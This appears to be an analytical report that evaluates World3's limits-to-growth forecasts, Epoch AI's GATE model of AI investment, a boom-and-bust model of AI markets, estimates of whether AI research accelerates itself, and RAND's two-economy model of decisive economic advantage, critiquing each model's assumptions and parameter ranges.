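The fit between carbon dioxide data and World3's pollution variable depends on the baseline subtracted from the data. World3 sets pollution in 1900 at zero, so Turner subtracted 300 parts per million, roughly the concentration in that year. Actual carbon dioxide rose 13% between 1970 and 2000, from about 326 to 370 parts per million. After the subtraction, it rose from 26 to 70, a factor of 2.7, which is not far from the threefold rise in the standard run. If Turner had subtracted the pre-industrial level of 280, the result would have only doubled.

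Herrington added discarded plastic as a second proxy for pollution. Pollution in the standard run was 20% below one proxy and 64% above the other, so the proxies differ by a factor of about two.

Even if carbon dioxide were a perfect proxy for the amount of pollution, its match with World3 wouldn't show whether the model is right about the harm done at higher levels. The pollution collapse depends on World3's damage curve, which assumes almost no harm at two or three times the 1970 level and a 10% cut in life expectancy at forty times. The data cover only the part of the curve with almost no harm, and carbon dioxide does its damage mainly by changing the climate rather than by poisoning people.

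Estimates of remaining resources are even less certain. Turner left out metals, which he considered plentiful, and treated fossil and nuclear fuels as interchangeable. His low estimate of the original energy stock, which left out most of the world's coal, was 60,000 exajoules, of which 76% remained in 2000. His high estimate was 150,000 exajoules, of which 91% remained. In the 2014 update, the low estimate matched the standard run and the high estimate matched the technology run, so a reader who doubts that resources are scarce can choose the high estimate and conclude that the same production data support the technology run.

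In Herrington's study, the resource data did not separate the four scenarios, because the gaps between model and data were practically identical in all of them. Nebel and his colleagues used yearly changes in fossil fuel consumption instead of estimating the remaining stock. That series is much more reliable, but it measures how fast people use resources, not how much is left.

### The turning points so far

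In the standard run, as Turner described it in 2014, industrial output per person starts to fall steeply in about 2015, the death rate rises from about 2020, and population shrinks from about 2030, the only one of these dates still to come.

The first prediction was wrong about timing. Nebel and his colleagues found that world industrial production was growing more slowly by the early 2020s, but could not yet see a turning point. The death rate rose in 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, for the first time since 1964. In World3, however, the death rate rises because of a shortage of food and services. Nebel and his colleagues also pointed to recent falls in human development and education, while acknowledging that World3 cannot reproduce short-term shocks such as the pandemic.

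In their own run, the collapse comes between 2024 and 2030. They cautioned that the timing of the peak was unreliable, and that the equations stop being useful after it because people would reorganise their economies during a collapse. A commentary published by Resilience nevertheless dated the start of industrial decline to the mid-2020s and the start of population decline to the mid-2030s. It is still too early to check the population date.

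*A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?* (Warm, 2026), a blog article that defends World3, informally checks the industrial date. Warm ran the recalibrated model and found that industrial output should have slumped by 2025. He saw no such slump in world production of motor vehicles, which had fallen after 2017 but recovered. He thought pandemic-era data had made the earlier team's estimate of resources too low.

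Warm then raised the initial resource stock from 1.3 to 1.55 trillion units, the value that best matched vehicle production. This moved the industrial peak to about the present. But vehicle production is a narrow measure of industrial output, and subsidies for electric cars have affected recent sales. His estimate from fossil fuel production gave a larger stock, about 1.8 trillion tonnes, but he was unsure whether tonnes of fuel correspond to World3's units. He also wrote that vehicle production might fit any of the three resource values he compared, depending on what happens between 2026 and 2028.

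Moving the date in this way is legitimate calibration, and the forecast of collapse could still come true later. But if every missed date leads to a larger assumed resource stock and a later date, no observation will ever count against the model. For a fair test, modelers would have to fix the stock now and specify how far output must rise, and by when, for the forecast to have failed.

### Testing the cause before the event

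The 1972 book did not predict a collapse by 2000, contrary to a common charge. All its runs show the world economy still growing in that year. The standard run also gave a fair estimate of the size of the world's population and industry thirty years ahead, which is respectable for such a simple model. Turner wrote that fully confirming the model's projected decline would require either that it happen or that researchers show beforehand that the model's thresholds and damage curves are accurate enough.

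He attempted the second of these for resources. Energy researchers measure how much energy a fuel yields for each unit spent on extracting it. If energy use is roughly proportional to the machinery in use, then

f ≈ energy spent on extraction / energy produced = 1 / energy return

Estimates for oil put the return between 10 and 20, so f lies between 5% and 10%. Turner assumed that about half the conventional oil had been used. At that point World3's curve lies between 5% and 20%, so the estimates are plausible.

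This is better evidence than matching totals, because it concerns the relationship that causes the decline. But it covers only one fuel and the beginning of the curve, and the collapse depends on the steep climb that comes next. Turner also tried a gentler curve, in which better technology keeps extraction cheap until only about a tenth of the resource remains. The collapse then came one to two decades later and was steeper.

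Researchers can study that part of the curve before the whole world reaches it, because individual oil fields and mining regions have already passed it. Their records could show how quickly costs rose and whether buyers switched to something else. World3's modellers used American oil exploration costs in this way. A long-range feedback model needs such evidence for each relationship that turns growth into decline, because accurately predicting decades of growth doesn't provide it.

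## Investment and adoption: the GATE model and a model of AI booms and busts

Investment follows a fixed rule in World3, but two recent models of AI investment replace that rule in opposite ways. In GATE, a planner who can see the whole future decides how much to spend on AI, and spends an enormous sum at once. In a model by Sabin Roman and Francesco Bertolotti, investors respond only to current sales, and markets can swing between boom and bust.

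### GATE: from dollars to digital workers

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, released GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous) in March 2025, with an online version that lets users change the assumptions. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), divides the model into three modules that form a reinforcing loop. Spending buys computing power, computing power automates work, and automated work raises output, which funds more spending.

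The first module tracks Q, the world's stock of AI hardware, measured by the number of calculations it can perform in a year. If I is the investment in new hardware and H is the number of calculations a year that one dollar buys, then

dQ/dt = I × H − δQ

where δ is the rate at which hardware fails or becomes obsolete, about 30% a year. Rapid expansion costs extra because chip factories take about two years to build, so doubling the money spent in a year buys less than twice as many chips.

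Better software gets more out of each calculation. Multiplying Q by software efficiency, S, gives what AI researchers call effective compute. Research spending raises S as follows, and H grows in the same way:

growth rate of S = θ × S^(−φ) × (research spending)^λ

If φ is positive, each advance makes the next one harder. Software research improves every machine already installed, while hardware research improves only new ones. Software and hardware both improve more slowly as they approach physical limits.

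In the second module, the planner divides effective compute between training new systems and running existing ones. The share of work tasks that AI can do depends mainly on the size of the largest training run. It stays at its starting level until training compute reaches a threshold, then rises linearly with the logarithm of compute until AI can do every task. If full automation takes 10,000 times as much compute as the threshold, each tenfold increase automates another quarter of the tasks that humans did at the start. Using more compute to run a system can partly replace training. In the paper's example, running a system with 100 times as much compute has the same effect as a tenfold larger training run.

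Compute used to run AI also determines the number of "digital workers" on each automated task:

digital workers = compute assigned to the task / compute needed to match one human

The third module combines human and digital labour with capital. With GATE's default values,

output = A × L^0.65 × K^0.35

where K is ordinary capital, A is a constant, and L combines the work done on all tasks. The tasks complement one another, so a shortage in one holds back the rest, a drag that economists call a Baumol effect. To see how strong it is, suppose that AI supplies unlimited labour for some tasks and none for the others. With capital unchanged, the default formula gives these multiples of the original output:

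| Share of tasks automated | Displaced workers do not change tasks | Displaced workers move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| 90% | 10 | 45 |

Tasks that are not yet automated limit output, but that limit is already well above the starting level of output while humans still do most of the work. This helps explain why growth in GATE speeds up long before full automation.

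### A planner with perfect foresight

GATE's planner divides each year's output among consumption, AI hardware, hardware research, software research and ordinary capital. It aims to maximise a typical household's well-being over time, discounting future well-being by 5% a year. The computer starts with a guess at these choices for 160 years, simulates the result, and adjusts the choices until it finds no further improvement. It reports only the first 80 years.

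GATE treats hardware, software and capital as stocks, and its equations for them would fit into any system dynamics model. It sets the flows differently, through a planner who decides on spending for 2025 knowing what AI will earn in 2060, rather than by applying a rule of thumb to late or incomplete information. The planner makes no forecasting errors, so GATE cannot produce the kind of overshoot that happens when a factory keeps its extra workers too long.

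Epoch AI added three optional frictions. The first represents companies that cannot capture all the benefits of their research. The planner underestimates the return on research by a chosen factor, plans the whole period in advance, and keeps to that plan even as research turns out better than expected. The second makes the planner uncertain about how far automation will go. The planner considers several possible paths, which look identical at first but level off at different points, and rules each one out when automation passes the point where that path levels off. In the third, workers whose tasks AI takes over cannot move to other tasks.

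None of these frictions allows investors to be too optimistic. The first makes the planner too cautious. In the second, the true path always leads to full automation, because Epoch AI wanted to study the transition to AI that can do all work. The planner may therefore worry about a plateau that never happens.

### Results that surprised the modellers

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the post announcing the model, reported that investment in computing could exceed 10% of world output, about fifty times the level at the time. In the model, the economy grew at 2 to 20 times its usual 3% a year during automation. With the default settings, the planner immediately devoted about a fifth of world output to AI.

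Three months later, Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, put the optimal investment for 2025 at $25 trillion. World wages total about $50 trillion a year, so a planner who expects AI to do all that work will pay a great deal to have that happen sooner. In the model, growth exceeded 20% a year once AI could do 30% of tasks, and reached 23% in 2027. Potlogea and Ho called the 2027 figure extremely unlikely to prove correct.

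The frictions in GATE reduced investment and growth less than its developers had expected. Underestimating the return on research by a factor of ten hardly changed investment in the first year. Adding a 50% chance that automation would never pass 30% of tasks reduced that investment from 24% of world output to about 15%. With all three frictions switched on, output still grew 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks.

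Potlogea and Ho said they could not fully explain why actual investment was so much lower. They suggested regulation, taxes, the cost of robots and investors' psychology as possible reasons, and accepted that GATE might be wrong in ways that investors could see. Still, they took the result as some evidence that the world was investing too little. That inference is weak, because such a large gap between a model and observed behaviour is also evidence against the model. The frictions they tested did not close the gap, so GATE probably leaves out whatever restrains real investors.

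The technical paper lists several omissions. GATE has no companies, prices, wages or interest rates. It ignores the supply of training data and treats all algorithmic progress as a way of saving compute. Tasks differ only in complexity, so disembodied AI can both write contracts and fix pipes. These assumptions mostly make automation look easier, but GATE also leaves out technical progress outside AI, including discoveries that AI might make, which would speed up growth. Epoch AI advised readers to use the results as a qualitative description of how AI might develop, not as precise predictions.

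### Booms and busts among linked technologies

*Toward a new AI winter?* (Roman and Bertolotti, 2026) examines how a technology boom could end. An AI winter is a period when funding and interest collapse, as they did in the 1980s after companies spent heavily on "expert systems", programs built from hand-written rules. The model is a set of differential equations on a network of ten technologies, each linked to about five related ones. It does not represent individual adopters.

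Each technology has a supply, a demand and a level of investment. They change as follows, where α measures how strongly investment responds to sales:

change in supply = 0.025 × investment − 0.05 × supply

change in demand = 0.01 × demand × (1 − demand / market size) − α × supply × demand

change in investment = α × supply × demand − 0.05 × investment

Without supply, demand would follow the S-shaped curve that Bass's equation gives when there is no advertising. Supply reduces demand by satisfying it. The model represents sales as α × supply × demand, and new investment is proportional to sales.

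A fourth equation links the technologies. Roman and Bertolotti have in mind cases like the transistor, which created uses for many other products. The market for a technology grows when demand for its neighbours is higher than demand for the technology itself, at a speed set by a diffusion rate, σ, and it never shrinks.

The bust comes from the delay between sales and supply. While demand is high, sales attract investment and supply grows. Supply keeps growing even after it starts to use up demand faster than demand can recover. Sales then fall, investment largely stops, and the excess supply gradually disappears. Once little of the excess is left, demand recovers and another boom begins, so the cycle needs no outside shock.

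For a single technology with a market size of 100, investment is too weak to sustain any supply when α is below 0.001. The market settles down when α is between 0.001 and about 0.005, and cycles indefinitely when α is higher.

In Roman and Bertolotti's formula, the upper threshold is inversely proportional to market size, so a market five times as large starts to cycle at a fifth of the investment response. This suggests why faster diffusion destabilises the network. With α at 0.001, the ten technologies settle down when σ is 0.001 but go through irregular booms and busts when σ is 0.005. In the unstable runs, market size keeps increasing, and each boom is generally larger than the last. Networks dominated by a few highly connected technologies become unstable at lower values of α and σ, because these hubs spread a local boom to every technology linked to them.

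Roman and Bertolotti describe the irregular cycles as chaotic, meaning that tiny differences at the start grow until two runs no longer resemble each other. They estimate that these differences grow at a rate of about 0.001 per unit of time, so they double roughly every 700 units. Supply and investment decay over about 20 units, so the unpredictability builds up slowly by comparison.

They also report that demand in the chaotic runs eventually collapses to zero. The equations don't seem to allow this as a lasting outcome, because demand that starts above zero can become tiny but never vanish, and it grows again once supply has decayed. The reported collapse may be a numerical artefact. A permanent AI winter would need another mechanism, such as investors who refuse to return.

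The evidence that real markets behave this way is thin. Roman and Bertolotti chose the parameters to illustrate typical behaviour and did not fit them to data. They compare the chaotic runs with 6.1 million transactions from 2017 to 2021 in non-fungible tokens (NFTs), digital certificates of ownership that people traded in a speculative boom. Both graphs show sharp peaks and collapses, but many mechanisms produce such a pattern. Roman and Bertolotti don't test the model against AI investment data.

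The paper's policy advice, slower investment and wider sharing of knowledge between technologies, also fits poorly with its full model. Faster diffusion prolongs growth in a simpler version without supply or investment, but in the full model it can set off the booms and busts. The paper partly addresses this problem by favouring open standards that spread links evenly and avoid creating hubs.

### Looking ahead or following sales

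If GATE's planner managed investment in Roman and Bertolotti's market, it would foresee the glut and cut investment before demand ran out. Roman and Bertolotti's investors, placed in GATE, would spend in proportion to current AI sales, so far less than a quarter of world output would go to AI in the first year, when AI does little of the world's work. Neither paper runs these combinations, but both results follow from the equations.

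The two models differ in how they treat demand as well as investment behaviour. In GATE, extra output always raises consumption, so demand for AI's work never runs out, whereas each sale in the boom-and-bust model uses up some demand. Even forward-looking investors in that model would therefore face a limit on demand that GATE's planner does not.

Real investors seem to fall between these extremes. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI companies pay for most of their spending with outside investment, not revenue. Their investors are therefore looking ahead, unlike those in the boom-and-bust model, but they can be wrong, unlike the planner in GATE. A model of an AI bubble would need investors who adjust their expectations to evidence, perhaps late, and sometimes expect too much.

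### Spending and adoption so far

If a tenth of world output was fifty times actual spending on computing in early 2025, that spending was about 0.2% of world output, or roughly $220 billion a year. The optimal spending in GATE for that year was more than a hundred times as high. The $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners had announced for their Stargate data centres, to be spent over several years, would have covered only 2% of that optimal amount.

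Spending has grown quickly since then, but without the immediate leap seen in GATE. According to estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues, the total stock of AI chips is growing about 3.3-fold a year and AI companies' revenue about threefold. The two rates would be similar if investment followed sales, as Roman and Bertolotti assume, but also if investors correctly expected revenue to triple. As with World3, it is hard to tell from years of growth whether a collapse will follow.

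Adoption looks slower from the customers' side. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed more than 5,000 executives for a 2026 study, and nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three. These are executives' own reports and expectations, and they don't measure how many people use AI. But they are far below GATE's 23% growth in 2027 and support Potlogea and Ho's doubts about that figure.

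Local opposition has also slowed construction. *The Economist* counted at least 20 American data-centre projects that developers cancelled for this reason in the first three months of 2026. GATE makes rapid building expensive, but neither it nor the boom-and-bust model includes local opposition that can block a project.

### Whether AI research now speeds itself up

In GATE, AI speeds up its own development mainly by making the economy richer. Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that the model cannot produce a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve one another without much growth in chips or the economy. Cunningham and colleagues study whether that more direct loop is already strong enough to sustain itself.

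An acceleration is self-sustaining if progress keeps getting faster with no increase in outside inputs, such as researchers and chips. Full automation of research is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. If each discovery makes the next one much harder, progress could slow down even with AI doing all the research.

They draw the loop as a system of stocks and flows and measure each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities along a loop gives its strength. After some rearrangement, the condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

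return to research × effect of better AI on research effort × effect of better algorithms on AI > 1

They set the first term at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both roughly tripled each year. For the third term, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI systems into one score. Tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about 7 points to that score.

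To keep efficiency tripling every year without outside help, those 7 points must roughly triple research effort, which means an increase of about 15% per point.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual increase at about 9% per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped programmers at all. In 2026, Anthropic staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain.

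The fourfold figure is probably too high, since it comes from people judging their own work. A survey of technical workers by the research organisation METR found gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Doubling productivity over 16 points would mean a gain of only about 4% per point. Faster coding also adds less to research as a whole, because experiments need computing power as well as labour.

The threshold is just as uncertain. The estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year dates from 2024 and covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text. Anson Ho estimated in 2026 that efficiency improves tenfold a year across all stages. If research inputs still tripled, the same formula would put the threshold at about 7%, below the 9% estimate. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold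 in six months. If total research inputs are now growing faster than threefold a year, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher.

The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues believe that each new point now adds more than earlier ones. In one comparison, Anthropic's Mythos Preview made better research decisions than humans 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. The loop could therefore cross the threshold while the long-run average is still below it. They conclude that the loop probably does not sustain itself yet but is getting stronger.

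A loop that crosses the threshold may also fall back below it. Suppose training a system involves two equally expensive processes and AI can improve only one. Even if the cost of that process fell to zero, the total cost would only halve, so progress would speed up for a while and then stall. Research may also run short of data or computing power for experiments. AI might become much better at tasks with easily checked answers, such as optimising code, but improve more slowly at other work in the economy.

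These estimates leave out the investment loop in GATE, where better AI raises revenue, which pays for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues also derive a condition that includes this loop, but testing it would require estimating five more elasticities, which they leave for later work. The loop makes self-sustaining acceleration easier to reach, so even if the result for research alone is below 1, acceleration could still be self-sustaining once investment is included.

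Companies also learn from one another. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback with the growing difficulty of research. It finds that shared improvements can make a group of organisations self-amplifying even when no single organisation is. The 9% estimate relies on Anthropic's staff and models, so it could miss part of a feedback loop that runs through several companies.

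## Two rival economies: RAND's model of lasting economic dominance

GATE models the world as a single economy, so it cannot show one country pulling ahead of another. The RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) models two economies, a leader and a follower, each of which could be a country or a bloc of countries. Both use artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that can do any work a human can.

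Rivals have usually caught up with technological leaders. Sytsma asks when the follower would instead keep falling further behind, and calls that situation a "decisive economic advantage". In this situation, feedback within the economy widens an early lead until the follower can no longer catch up. The term adapts the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage", a lead big enough for world domination, but concerns income rather than military power.

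### Three gaps and their equations

The model has three main stocks, each a gap between the two economies. Δx is the gap in technology (how productive each unit of labour is), Δz is the gap in deployment (how much AI labour the economy puts to work), and Δh is the gap in hardware, such as chips, data centres and power supply. Each gap is the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's, so 0 means equality, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means a hundred times as much.

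change in Δx per year = φ + λx Δx + β × (Δz or Δh, whichever is smaller)

change in Δz per year = ξ + ρ Δx + λz Δz − τ × (Δz − Δh, if positive)

change in Δh per year = ψ + μ Δy + λh Δh

Δy is the income gap. The table explains the coefficients and gives the range that Sytsma allows for each.

| Coefficient | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | The leader's temporary head start in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 |
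| λx | Effect of the technology gap on its own growth | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | The same for deployment | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | The same for hardware | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much technology improves through experience of using AI | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology increases deployment | 0 to 1 |
| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| μ | How much of an income lead turns into new hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |

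A negative λ represents a balancing loop in which the follower narrows the gap by copying, licensing or investing. At λ = −0.14, for example, the gap halves in about five years. Only λx can be positive, in which case better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster than the follower can catch up.

Sytsma bases the range for λz on the spread of smartphones and the range for λh on the time it takes to build chip factories and data centres. There is no precedent for β and ρ, so their ranges are deliberately wide. The head start lasts 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then fades. If φ is 0.5, the leader's technology is about 1.65 times as good as the follower's after one year.

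Income also depends on ordinary capital, such as buildings and machines:

Δy = 0.3 × capital gap + 0.7 × (Δx + Δz)

If capital adjusts quickly, investors immediately give the leader as much capital as its higher productivity can use, and a twofold lead in productivity becomes a twofold lead in income. If capital adjusts slowly, the same productivity lead at first raises relative income only 1.6-fold. Closing half of the remaining gap to a twofold income lead then takes 8 to 14 years, depending on how fast capital wears out.

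Capital can be fast or slow, and hardware can be slack (enough for the planned deployment) or binding. Together these make four cases:

| | Hardware slack | Hardware binding |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast capital** | Technology and deployment feed each other, and income follows at once | Income pays for the hardware that limits learning |
| **Slow capital** | The same loop, but income follows late | The same hardware loop, with a delay in income |

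The modeller fixes the speed of capital for each run, but hardware can start or stop being a constraint as the gaps change. Oddly, this depends on how the leader's lead in deployment compares with its lead in hardware, rather than on whether it has as much hardware as it needs. A leader with more chips than it could use would still be held back if its lead in deployment were larger than its lead in chips.

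### When a lead feeds itself

Suppose that hardware is slack and the head start is over. The first two equations become

change in Δx per year = λx Δx + β Δz

change in Δz per year = ρ Δx + λz Δz

Take the case where both λ are negative, so that each gap would close if left alone. A technology gap of 1 pushes the deployment gap up until the closing force balances the push, which happens when Δz equals ρ/|λz|. A deployment gap of that size can in turn sustain a technology gap β/|λx| times as large. One trip round the loop therefore turns a gap of 1 into a gap of βρ/(λxλz). If that is more than 1, both gaps keep growing, so the condition for divergence is

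βρ > λxλz

If λx is positive, the right-hand side is negative, because λz is always negative. The condition then holds for any β and ρ, and every lead grows.

After a while the two gaps keep a fixed proportion and grow at the same yearly rate, g. Putting this into the equations gives (g − λx)(g − λz) = βρ, and the larger solution is

g = (λx + λz)/2 + √[((λx − λz)/2)² + βρ]

The gaps are logarithms, so doubling a gap squares the ratio it represents. At a rate of 0.14, a gap doubles every five years, so a twofold lead becomes fourfold after five years and sixteenfold after ten.

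Sytsma illustrates the model with four sets of parameter values. In the "scaling wall", progress in AI levels off and rivals catch up. In the "intelligence explosion", AI speeds up its own improvement. In the "development flywheel", rivals copy quickly but the leader learns a lot from using AI. In the "stable gap", all the forces are moderate. Sytsma plots these economies' paths. The growth rates below follow from the equations with fast capital.

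| Example | λx | λz | β | ρ | Rate with slack hardware | Rate with the hardware limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.1 | −0.18 | −0.22 |
| Intelligence explosion | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Development flywheel | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Stable gap | −0.15 | −0.15 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.13 | −0.02 |

When hardware is not a constraint, the flywheel grows by far the fastest of the four, although its technology spreads quickly to the follower. The "stable gap" is not stable.

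### What the hardware limit changes

When hardware binds, the leader learns only from the AI it can actually run, so β multiplies Δh instead of Δz. Planned deployment drops out of the loop. What remains is a longer chain in which hardware allows learning, learning improves technology, better technology raises income, and income pays for more hardware. With fast capital and a negative λx, this loop makes the lead grow if

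βμ > λx(λh + μ)

The loop is usually much weaker than the flywheel, because μ is at most 0.1 in the main simulations while ρ can reach 1. In the flywheel example, the growth rate falls from 0.70 to 0.15, so the gap doubles every four and a half years instead of every year. This lower rate is close to the rate in the intelligence explosion example, which fits Sytsma's finding that the two examples end with comparable income gaps.

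The limit is never in effect for long in the intelligence explosion, because the leader's hardware lead outgrows its deployment lead. But this example uses a μ of 0.15, which is above the highest value in the main simulations.

In the stable gap, the limit turns growth into a very slow decline. The gap would take about 32 years to halve, so it looks almost constant over the 20 years of the simulation. Raising μ from 0.05 to 0.065 would make it grow instead. Sytsma tested the examples by moving key parameters up or down by 20% and found the same type of outcome in at least 80 of 81 runs for each. But very slow growth in the gap is hard to distinguish from very slow decline over 20 years.

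Scarce hardware can therefore help the leader as well as slow it down. If the leader can use its extra income to buy capacity faster than the follower can build it, the shortage becomes what Sytsma calls a moat. This can happen even when the underlying technology spreads freely, and it is probably the report's most interesting theoretical result.

### The 4,000 runs

Sytsma then used Monte Carlo sampling, drawing each uncertain coefficient independently, with every value in its range equally likely. Sytsma ran the model 500 times for each combination of head-start length and capital speed, 4,000 times in all. The gap eventually closes in about 21% of the runs. In another 28% it grows, but the leader's income does not reach a hundred times the follower's within 20 years. In the other 2,024 runs, or 51%, it does. For two economies that start out equal, a hundredfold gap means the leader grows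 about 26 percentage points a year faster for two decades.

A longer head start hardly affects whether the gap grows, because φ, ξ and ψ do not appear in the conditions for divergence, but it does make the gap larger. With fast capital, 46% of runs reach a hundredfold gap after a three-month head start and 62% after a two-year one. With slow capital, the figures are 39% and 58%.

In 1,942 of the 2,024 extreme runs, λx is above zero. Of the other 82, reinvestment in hardware drives 80 and the flywheel alone drives two. When λx is negative, about 86% of draws from these ranges satisfy the flywheel condition, βρ > λxλz, but deployment then grows until it reaches the hardware limit, and the slower loop takes over.

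Sytsma classifies every run with a positive λx as an intelligence explosion, including runs with a λx of 0.01, which by itself would take 69 years to double a gap. The other loops also operate in these runs, as Sytsma acknowledges, so the count doesn't measure how much of the divergence comes from AI improving itself.

The divergent runs that stay below a hundredfold gap have an average income ratio of only 1.3 after 20 years. They still count as cases of decisive economic advantage because the gap is growing. Few runs end up between these small gaps and the extreme ones. Lowering the threshold from a hundredfold to a fiftyfold gap adds only about one percentage point to the share of extreme runs.

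### Why the shares are not probabilities

λx ranges from −0.30 to 0.50, so 62.5% of the draws are positive. Given the other parameters' ranges, every positive draw produces divergence, whether or not hardware is a binding constraint. The choice of range therefore determined about four-fifths of the divergent runs in advance.

About 1,500 of the 4,000 runs probably had a negative λx, and 82 of those reached a hundredfold gap. If Sytsma had ended the range of λx at zero, about 5% of runs would have reached that gap instead of 51%, and more than half would have converged.

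Sytsma's online summary, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, reports that 40% to 60% of simulations reached the hundredfold gap and concludes that decisive dynamics "do not require exceptional assumptions". That conclusion is hard to accept because 96% of those cases need a positive λx, and the full report finds no historical precedent for one.

The upper limit of 0.5 comes from a short calculation. AI software has recently doubled its efficiency about every six months, which is a logarithmic growth rate of 1.4 a year. Sytsma supposes that automated research makes this four times as fast for the leader, an extra 3 × 1.4 = 4.2 a year. Half of that is assumed to matter for technology in general, and a quarter of the resulting lead to survive copying:

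0.25 × 0.5 × 4.2 ≈ 0.53

Both fractions are rough. If only a tenth of the lead survived copying, the limit would be 0.21.

This number is also used in a way that does not match how it was calculated. The calculation gives the speed at which the leader pulls away, in logarithmic units a year, but the equation multiplies λx by the existing gap, Δx. The two agree only when Δx is 1, meaning the leader's technology is 2.7 times as good. Beyond that point, the equation makes the leader pull away faster and faster, which the calculation does not support. With a λx of 0.5 and no other forces, a 1% lead in technology would become a ratio with 96 digits after 20 years.

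Sytsma describes the runs as a way to explore mechanisms under deep uncertainty and does not offer the shares as forecasts. This is a recognised use of simulation. *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993), also from RAND, distinguishes it from prediction and argues that it needs different methods. But according to *Validation of exploratory modeling*, researchers still have to justify how they sampled the possibilities and how they drew conclusions from the runs. Sampling a wide range of inputs helps researchers discover what could happen, but counting the outcomes within that range treats its limits as evidence.

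The robustness checks do not remove this difficulty, because none of those that Sytsma describes narrows the range of λx. Reducing capital's share of income from 0.3 to 0.1 changed the share of divergent runs by less than one percentage point, and a wider range for depreciation made no material difference. Neither parameter appears in the conditions for divergence given above, so large changes were unlikely.

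### Whether followers can copy the leader

The sign of λx depends on whether self-improvement outpaces copying. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a tentative essay on the same question, treats copying as the strongest objection. Followers can avoid repeating the leader's discoveries by buying the product, taking it apart, hiring people who know how it works, or stealing the design.

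Commercial interests also favour copying. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside whichever country leads in AI, so its companies would earn a great deal by selling services abroad. Other countries would then build the new machines within their borders. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only through a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

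A later RAND framework, *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), suggests the same for any single capability. It starts from the observation that reproducing a frontier capability tends to become cheaper once a developer has demonstrated it. This doesn't determine the sign of λx, since the leader may have advanced further by the time the follower catches up with its earlier work.

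### Trying to stop the leader

In a second experiment, the follower responds once the leader's income reaches five times its own. Sytsma took the runs that had ended in a hundredfold gap and restarted them from the fivefold point with changed coefficients. "Full-stack denial" represents measures such as tight controls on advanced chips and limits on the leader's supply chains. The medium version cuts β and μ by 20%, raises τ by 40%, and lowers λx by 0.04 and λh by 0.02. "Ecosystem containment" tries to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The medium version cuts β by 10% and ρ by 20% and lowers λz by 0.02. The weak version of each policy halves these changes, and the strong version makes them 1.5 times as large.

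The table shows the percentage of runs in which the policy prevented a hundredfold gap by year 20.

| Policy | Strength | λx above zero | λx below zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0 | 30.1 |
| | Medium | 6.2 | 67.5 |
| | Strong | 11.5 | 92.8 |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3 | 9.6 |
| | Medium | 0.6 | 14.5 |
| | Strong | 0.8 | 19.3 |

When medium denial did not prevent the hundredfold gap, it delayed the gap by an average of 0.9 years in the first group and 4.9 years in the second. The second group contains only about 80 runs, so its percentages could easily be off by several points.

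The growth-rate formulas show why the groups differ. In the flywheel example, medium denial weakens every link of the hardware loop and cuts the growth rate from 0.15 to about 0.05. In the intelligence explosion, it cuts the rate from 0.14 to only 0.10, because λx is still positive. In other runs λx is as high as 0.5, so reducing it by 0.04 has little effect. The poor result therefore reflects the small size of the cut as well as the nature of an explosion. A cut of 0.4 would do much better in the model, but nobody has measured how much export controls or any other policy would change λx.

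Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. The explosive runs fit this conclusion fairly well. Strong denial prevented the extreme gap in about a quarter of them when it started early, and in far fewer when it started late. In the other runs, the success rate of strong denial changed little across the earlier starting points. Increasing the strength of denial, however, raised the success rate from 30% to 93% at the fivefold gap.

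In the model, an early policy does better mainly because the gap has less time to grow at the old rate before the policy begins. The online summary instead attributes the benefit to weaker feedback at the start. But the coefficients in the equations don't change with the size of the gap, so the feedback gets stronger only if hardware stops being a binding constraint. Real policies may well become less effective as a rival gets richer, since a richer rival can find other suppliers or fund its own. To represent this, a model would need coefficients that change with the gap.

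### Fixed coefficients and perfect substitutes

Holding the coefficients fixed also affects the main result. A follower that is far behind has more to copy and more reason to try, so the forces that close the gap may become stronger as it widens. Sytsma notes that this would make divergence less common and limit the gap to a very large but finite size. Coefficients could also change in the leader's favour, for example if more capable AI learned more from each year of use.

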